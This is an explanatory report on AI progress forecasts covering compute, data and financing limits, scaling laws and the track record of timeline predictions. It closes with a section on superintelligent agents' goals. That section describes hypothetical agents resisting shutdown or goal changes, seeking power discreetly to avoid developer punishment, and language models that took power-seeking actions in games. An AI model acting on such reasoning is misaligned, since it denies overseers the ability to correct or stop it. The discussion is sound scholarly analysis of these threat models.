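More efficient algorithms could relieve this shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs in the formula double and so does the pace of research. This only works for ideas that researchers can test in small models. Ideas that show their value only at the largest scale still take as much computing power to test as before, because a company tends to use its efficiency gains to train more capable models on all its chips.

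AI agents that do research need chips to run on, and so do the experiments that test their ideas. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between the two, whereas hiring another human researcher took no chips away from experiments. The scarcer chips and power are, the more a company's progress depends on how well it chooses which ideas to test. The AI Futures Project expects AI to improve quickly at this skill, known as research taste, while Narayanan expects it to remain largely human.

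METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the 12 months to autumn 2027. Its evaluators are not confident about this, because their understanding changed several times as they received more detailed information. The finding is about continued progress, which requires less than continued acceleration, although they see a significant risk of that too. It supports forecasts for 2027 much more than forecasts for 2028 or 2029, when faster research would put more strain on every input.

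## Whether compute, data and money can sustain the trend

For most of the past decade, AI companies have improved their models partly by using several times more computing power each year. This can't continue indefinitely, because chips, electricity and money are limited. If growth in computing power slows before AI can automate research, progress will probably slow too, unless more efficient algorithms make up the difference.

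### What scaling laws predict

A *scaling law* describes how a model's prediction error falls as its developer spends more compute on training. The usual measure of error is *loss*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A simple version of the law is

*L* = *E* + *kC*⁻ᵃ

Here *C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that no model can avoid because text is never fully predictable, and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers fit to data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study implies that *a* is about 0.15. At that value, ten times as much compute removes 29% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 100 times as much. Each further halving takes another factor of about 100, so two halvings take about 10,000 times as much compute.

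The law doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the clearest illustration. It reports the losses of OpenAI's own pretrained models on computer code that the company had kept out of training. The losses are given as log-perplexity, which is another name for the same measure. The table converts each figure into the geometric average probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

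| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Resolving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" |

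Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says it was not at all clear in advance that a rise of seven percentage points would lead to a model resolving open problems, and he doesn't know what the next range will bring. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that the mathematical gains may not have come from lower perplexity, since the models also improved in many other ways at the same time.

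The series also doesn't capture a lot of progress. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although time horizons grew from minutes to hours in that period. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning produced most of that gain, and OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Perplexity has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

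The shape of the curve is uncertain. Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of data. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could hide real progress in the flat years. Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, split into tokens the same way. It scored 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so companies can compare models this way if they share a test.

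### The cost of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Companies can also use more compute for reinforcement learning, or let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the returns from each using charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute per answer typically raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training compute.

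At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning at little extra cost because they had used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once it takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In November 2025, Ord thought most leading companies were close to this point and that xAI had perhaps reached it. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this source of cheap progress ran out. After that, companies would have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

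Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these costs don't stay high. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, a newer model needed only 5 million, so the same score cost about a third as much, even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It also thinks Ord's data is too thin to support his 10,000x figure, because better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. But it agrees that models usually need longer outputs to benefit from reinforcement learning.

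Ord's argument is about what the newest abilities cost, while much of Epoch AI's reply is about what abilities cost once they are older. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores has required more expensive models. A company that wants to automate research can't wait two years for the newest abilities to become cheap.

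A company can still afford AI agents if they cost less than human labour. Redwood Research estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. Bills have grown because models take on longer tasks. If a company pays for two attempts to get one success, the cost is about 6%, plus the time people spend finding out which attempt worked. In METR's NanoGPT test, however, agents lost their cost advantage by the time budgets reached a few thousand dollars. Agents may therefore be cheap for ordinary software tasks but not for finding new improvements to a heavily optimised program.

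Ord also wrote that gains from larger pretraining runs had stalled. This was reasonable at the time, since GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI chose to use less because competitors were gaining on it and extensive post-training is quicker to develop on a smaller model. The perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen since then, which supports Epoch AI's explanation and counts against the idea that pretraining had reached its limit.

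### How fast the inputs are growing

Estimates of growth differ partly because some measure the compute used to train models, while more recent ones measure company spending, which also pays for serving customers. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

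| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x |
| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips | 4.1x |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | About 3x to 3.5x |
| Efficiency in the NanoGPT speedrun | More than 5x |
| Cost of a given level of ability | Falls 5x to 10x |

The figure for memory bandwidth comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 3.5x estimate of algorithmic efficiency comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which found it consistent with earlier work by Epoch AI. The speedrun figure is calculated from the 33-fold speed-up over about two years that The Decoder reported. It is probably too high for frontier models, because volunteers can test an idea on a tiny model in minutes, while a company may need weeks to find out whether it works at full scale. The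 last row is higher still because it includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

### Limits between 2027 and 2030

**Power.** In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the compute in the largest data centre multiplies by five each year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, its power demand will multiply by about 3.6 each year and exceed 150 gigawatts by autumn 2030. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that all data centres together will demand about that much in 2030. Developers can spread training over several sites or let each run last longer, but this would only postpone the problem. The compute used in the largest training runs is therefore very unlikely to keep growing 5x a year until the end of 2030.

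Fast memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Agents need a lot of it because they keep long records of their work. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects a shortage soon if current trends continue, which would make the best models more expensive and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. But AI companies would still have enough automated researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

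**Money.** Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's study of who uses the world's AI compute. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest US technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, use savings or find investors to keep increasing their spending. Todd estimates that compute has historically become about 30% cheaper each year, although rental prices rose by 30% over four months earlier in 2026. At the historical rate, buying four times as much compute each year requires 2.8 times as much spending each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach almost $8 trillion in 2029, about a quarter of US economic output.

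The largest AI developers don't need the whole industry to grow that fast. Most AI compute probably goes to other uses, so for a few years the developers can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. That may be why Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic, while The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. The Information was introducing a discussion with executives from smaller cloud companies, which have to finance data centres without revenue like Google's or Microsoft's. Building costs are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that it can cost up to $50 billion. At those prices, McKinsey's projected 156 gigawatts would cost about $6 trillion to $8 trillion.

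**Data.** The Chinchilla study implies that training data should grow roughly with the square root of compute, so five times as much compute requires 2.2 times as much text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, 20 times as much as Meta used for Llama 3 that year. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, they will run out of public text in early 2028. They can train on the same text several times or have models generate more, and generation works best where a program can check the result. A data shortage would therefore slow progress least in mathematics and coding, the areas that matter most for automating AI research.

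### How a slowdown in compute would delay AI

Whitfill and his co-authors, one of whom works at METR, modelled what happens to time horizons if compute grows more slowly. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on experiments, and that each gain makes the next one harder to find. After a while, efficiency then grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which compute for experiments grows:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of compute for experiments

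Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of efficiency, and the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

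As evidence, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families, whose developers used the same algorithms for every size. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the gains became smaller for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this comparison decisive.

Recent progress also fits the model poorly. The model started from a seven-month doubling time, but time horizons have grown much faster than that since 2024. Infobae reports that METR found faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. If models can already do week-long tasks and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, before a slowdown starting in 2028 could delay them.

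The effect of a slowdown in compute depends heavily on whether efficiency gains slow with it. Suppose compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If compute growth falls to 2x and efficiency growth is unaffected, effective compute still grows 6x a year, which is about two-thirds of the former pace on a logarithmic scale (log 6 / log 15 = 0.66).

But if efficiency depends entirely on experiments, as in the formula above, its growth falls from 3x to 1.6x a year. Effective compute then grows only 3.2x a year, or 43% of the former pace. Efficiency may depend partly on research labour, including AI labour. The middle row of the table uses the weights from Greenblatt's formula (55% labour and 45% compute) and assumes labour keeps growing 5x a year.

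| What efficiency depends on | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Share of former pace | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor labour | 3x | 6x | 66% | 3.9 years |
| Labour and compute | 2.3x | 4.5x | 56% | 4.6 years |
| Compute alone | 1.6x | 3.2x | 43% | 5.9 years |

Without the slowdown, a thousandfold gain would take 2.6 years. Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence would require, but if it takes a thousandfold gain over the December 2026 level, the original trend would produce it in mid-2029. A slowdown that began immediately would delay it until after 2029 in every row.

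### Large gains without more compute

Limits on inputs can slow a trend that depends on them, but someone could still find an algorithm that makes much better use of existing chips. In the example, efficiency would have to grow 7.5x a year to offset the slowdown completely. That is more than twice the usual estimates for frontier training, though not much more than volunteers achieved on NanoGPT.

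Pachocki thinks such a jump is possible. He points out that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and says AI could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as early as 2027, as it did in mathematics. But he acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks.

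AI companies recently achieved a large gain at little extra cost. Ord estimates that they increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and this helped turn chatbots into systems that could reason through long problems. Forecasts based only on the growth of training compute would have missed most of that gain. Companies can't repeat such an increase at so little extra cost, because reinforcement learning is no longer a tiny part of the budget, and nobody knows whether another method with equally cheap gains exists.

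## How earlier forecasts have fared

Current forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to 2050 or later. Many of these forecasters also made predictions about 2025 and 2026 that can now be checked. Most expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. But nearly all the predictions that have come due are about test scores and revenue, and getting those right doesn't show that someone can predict when superintelligence will arrive.

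### Four methods and four questions

The research group AI Impacts asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to estimate when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

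In 2016 the surveyed researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that this date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before any model had a time horizon of an hour. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

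Quoting a single year also hides how unsure the respondents are. For an earlier survey, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The wording of the question still matters too, since the most recent forecast for machines that can do every occupation is 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date for occupations to the time it takes to deploy AI in the economy. But AI Impacts asked when it would become possible to automate occupations, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

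The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record on ordinary forecasting questions. In the April and May round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. With the 20% chance that it doesn't happen included, the experts' probability of agreement by 2050 falls to about 40%, and it would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

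Metaculus is an open platform that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. In the second half of 2026, its median date for the first general AI system varied between November 2030 and October 2032. Longterm Wiki lists the criteria, which include a Turing test, robotic abilities and high scores on two older benchmarks. A system that could replace every AI researcher would fail if it couldn't control a robot. Meeting all the criteria also wouldn't guarantee that a system could do a job.

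**Explicit models.** The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for an AI that replaces human AI researchers. In August, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates assume companies move as fast as technically feasible. Their median dates for the automated coder at that time were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland gave the latest of these dates and a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

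| Method | Median date | What has to happen | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science |
| Panel of experts | 2050 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 |
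| Open platform | 2030 to 2032 | One system meets a fixed list of criteria, including robotics | None stated |
| Explicit model | 2027 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best people without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

None of these dates is for superintelligence. Different definitions explain only some of the differences between them. The survey's milestone should come later than the panel's, because it includes physical work and requires AI to be cheaper than people, but the survey's date is eight years earlier. Either the two groups of experts disagree about the technology, or their answers depend on how the question is asked.

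Forecasts of superintelligence itself are rarer. According to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the platform's forecasters expected superintelligence 42 months after the first "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than the one in the table, when asked in February 2025. They expected weakly general AI in October 2027, which would put superintelligence in spring 2031. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed and 20.6% expected it in six to ten years. These answers are hard to interpret because 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed.

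The survey and the panel both predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so they can't show how much it changed expert opinion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that some observers who had been more sceptical partly changed their minds. But even most people who fear an AI takeover still thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He thinks many people were making updates they should have made earlier.

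### Most forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. The table combines some of his examples with results from the Forecasting Research Institute.

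| Prediction | Who made it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters; experts | 2.3%; 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | Median expert | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
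| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Median expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The Olympiad forecasts come from posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The coding forecast comes from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which notes that the experts had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

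The biggest miss was in mathematics, where the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd counted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 as a likely solution, although nobody had yet validated it independently. The Riemann proof two months later is a clearer case. It came about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, though the AI had a human partner. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

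He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly steady exponential progress raises low scores. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in a few months, the same rate of growth takes it to 8% over the next few months, not 6%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate.

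Forecasters who expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% predicted, 82% actual) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (88% predicted, 81% actual). Even this group underestimated the leading companies' annualised revenue, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

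### Dates that passed, and dates that moved later

Other forecasts have been too early. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, but the question was still open after that month. Anthropic has predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt made that prediction precise enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance.

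Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders predict for six months from now will happen in six to eighteen months. That adds at most a year to a six-month forecast, but tripling a two-year forecast would add four years. A company leader who predicts superintelligence for 2028 could be as accurate as in earlier forecasts and still be wrong about whether it arrives by the end of 2029.

In December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 30 May 2027. By June 2026, it had moved to 23 June 2028, although benchmark scores had risen steeply in between. A median date can move later just because time passes without the event, so the change does not necessarily mean that the forecasters had been too optimistic. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every month and the median wait is 29 months, as it was in December 2024. If 18 months pass without the event, the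 median wait is still 29 months, so the median date has moved 18 months later. The Metaculus date moved only 13 months, which suggests that forecasters took some of the progress into account.

A forecast's criteria can also make its date later. If a system has to meet every condition on a list, the date depends on the condition it meets last, so higher mathematics scores don't necessarily bring the date forward.

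### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. It made enough numerical predictions for its pace to be compared with that of real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that events in 2025 moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. With an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

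The authors got 65% by averaging across categories, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. Taking the median of the individual predictions instead gives 84%. At that pace, the same period would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, roughly a year earlier than at 65%.

Grading a single prediction also takes judgement. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI Futures Project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had originally published, which contained an error. The project graded the benefit of AI to software research as behind schedule mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how large that benefit had been in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, it conceded that this grade was arguably too harsh.

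Outsiders can judge a prediction differently from the people who made it. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Its authors used a score of 74.5% for that date and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used 82%, from a model released at the end of September, and called the prediction "remarkably close".

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their overall estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues then interpreted METR's report as putting the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the scenario. Naam's figures for research tasks at OpenAI suggest slower progress than the scenario predicted.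 AI companies have earned more than it predicted, but their systems are less able to work alone.

It is also unclear how much a pace of 65% counts against *AI 2027*. Todd says that the scenario described its authors' most likely single outcome, which came earlier than their median. If so, they already expected reality to lag behind it. But in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Falling behind his median is stronger evidence that his forecast was too early.

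### How far a good record carries over

In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can predict fast gains on every test and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think the tests leave out most of what matters. An accurate forecast of FrontierMath scores is therefore little help in deciding whether AGI is near or decades away.

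The forecasts in the record aren't independent either. If five forecasts each had a separate 50% chance of being too low, all five would be too low about 3% of the time, but if one cause decided them all, they would all be too low about half the time. The faster trend since 2024 raised scores in mathematics and coding together, so much of Todd's list may reflect a single mistake. METR's finding in November also surprised many forecasters at once, so their earlier agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

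In August, Kokotajlo gave the acceleration inferred in November a probability of less than 4%. Events that a *calibrated* forecaster gives a 4% chance happen about once in 25 times, so one miss doesn't prove that he is badly calibrated. It does favour anyone who thought the acceleration more likely. A forecaster who gave it 20% gains credibility relative to Kokotajlo by a factor of at least five, but loses most of that gain if METR's estimate is too high.

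Nobody can measure the calibration of forecasts about the first superintelligence, because it can happen only once. People have to infer it from forecasts on ordinary questions, and skill on those may not carry over. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a related problem with AI forecasting systems. They now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions (what would happen if something else happened first) when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The 2050 and 2027 dates are both conditional.

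A model can also have sound premises and give the wrong date. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when companies would have it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her report anticipated the AI boom but that its central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. An error in a growth rate can easily shift a forecast by that much. If AGI needs a billion times more effective compute, getting there takes 30 years when effective compute doubles every year and 15 when it quadruples.

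Graders also influence the record by choosing which predictions to check and when. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade. Predictions about benchmarks come due first and are the easiest to score, so they dominate any early assessment. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that they had overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

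People who expect superintelligence soon can reply that repeated errors in one direction are still informative. A good forecaster's estimate should be as likely to move later as earlier when new evidence arrives. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, so a reader of the latest survey should expect the next date to be earlier still. Correlation weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because the underestimates began before the faster trend of 2024.

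The size of the correction is much less certain. If the survey date keeps moving earlier as fast as it did between October 2023 and December 2024, it will equal the current date in early 2028. At the slower pace of 2016 to 2022, that would happen in about 2038. Correcting the 2042 date for past errors could therefore move it four years earlier or fourteen. Survey dates have not always moved earlier, either. A survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), had already given 2040 to 2050, under a different definition.

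## What present systems reveal about the properties of a superintelligence

An exact arrival date for superintelligence would not establish its goals, reliability or capabilities. Nobody can test such a system before it exists, so researchers argue from theory that applies to any agent, from trends across increasingly capable models, and from game programs that already outplay every human.

### Intelligence and final goals

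Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses about the goals of an intelligent machine. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. One of the two, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have. For example, a system could be excellent at planning and have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

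He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complex goal, and an intelligent system that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, because a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever makes a person care about them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

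Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. If the thesis is right, nobody can count on a system becoming benevolent just because it is intelligent. But that doesn't make it likely that a system trained by a particular company will have a strange or hostile goal.

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is meant to support predictions. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A sand-counting system can count more grains if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it might then stop counting. Other considerations can outweigh these reasons. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it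 to keep a bargain.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. The world has a finite number of states, each state gives the agent some reward, and the agent follows the policy that gets the most reward. In this model, the *power* of a state is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

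Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, which is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states takes the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. With *n* states to choose from, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so more options mean more power. For a similar reason, shutdown is rarely the best choice. If a far-sighted agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, then shutdown is best for one in ten random goals.

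The theorems apply when the options that one action leaves open include a copy of the options that another leaves open. They don't require random rewards. Some goals still favour the action with fewer options. But of the goals produced by swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.

The theorems are about optimal policies, which trained systems don't have. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory to learned policies, and they made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

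### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than the ones its defenders support. Even if power is useful for many goals, an agent may not pursue it, or may stop far short of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

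He also objects to counting goals. Suppose designers add 90 states to the agent that has ten final states. The agent can move between the new states but never leave them, and while there it does something harmless, such as counting imaginary sheep. By the same counting, about 90% of random goals would lead the agent to lock itself into this "Dreamland". If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But a sensible agent might value all 90 states much the same, in which case the prediction fails and the number of states is a poor guide to whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

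Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the goal it has, so how it would act if its rewards were rearranged matters only if training could easily have given it the corresponding goals. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering people could remove some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

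Defenders reply, first, that training may reward the pursuit of power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power often leads to results that developers reward. If developers punish only the power-seeking they notice, they may teach a system to seek power discreetly. The same paper cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This reply doesn't depend on counting goals, and researchers can test it on present systems.

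The second reply concerns very powerful agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may have limited predictive use, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a larger budget is more useful for some goals and more time for others. But near-absolute power would include both, and Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power.

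No present system has such a chance. Today's models rarely try to seize power, but if Tarsney is right, that is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence that could succeed would try. Thorstad's objections still show that the theorems alone can't establish that it would.

### What theory rules out

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, examines the limits any superintelligence would face. Its definition of superintelligence is stricter than Bostrom's. In virtually every field, the system would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts using the technology of 2010 to work on a single problem for ten years.

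Their theoretical upper limit is AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of the report's co-authors. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It updates these weights as it makes observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average over all computable tasks if simpler tasks count for more. But no computer can run AIXI, so it can't show how much intelligence a company could get from a data centre.

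Other limits are easier to relate to particular abilities. The figures for weather, medicine and energy in this table are illustrative calculations.

| Source of the limit | What no system can do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | Determine for every program whether it will eventually stop | Determine this for many of the programs people write |
| Complexity | Play provably perfect chess, which requires too large a search | Play far better than any person |
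| Unpredictable dynamics | Forecast the weather indefinitely, if small errors double every two days | Forecast about 20 days further with measurements 1,000 times as precise |
| Limited data | Reliably tell a 51% recovery rate from 50% using a few hundred patients | Use other evidence, such as how the drug works |
| Physics | Erase a bit at room temperature with less than about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | Erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits per second with one gigawatt |

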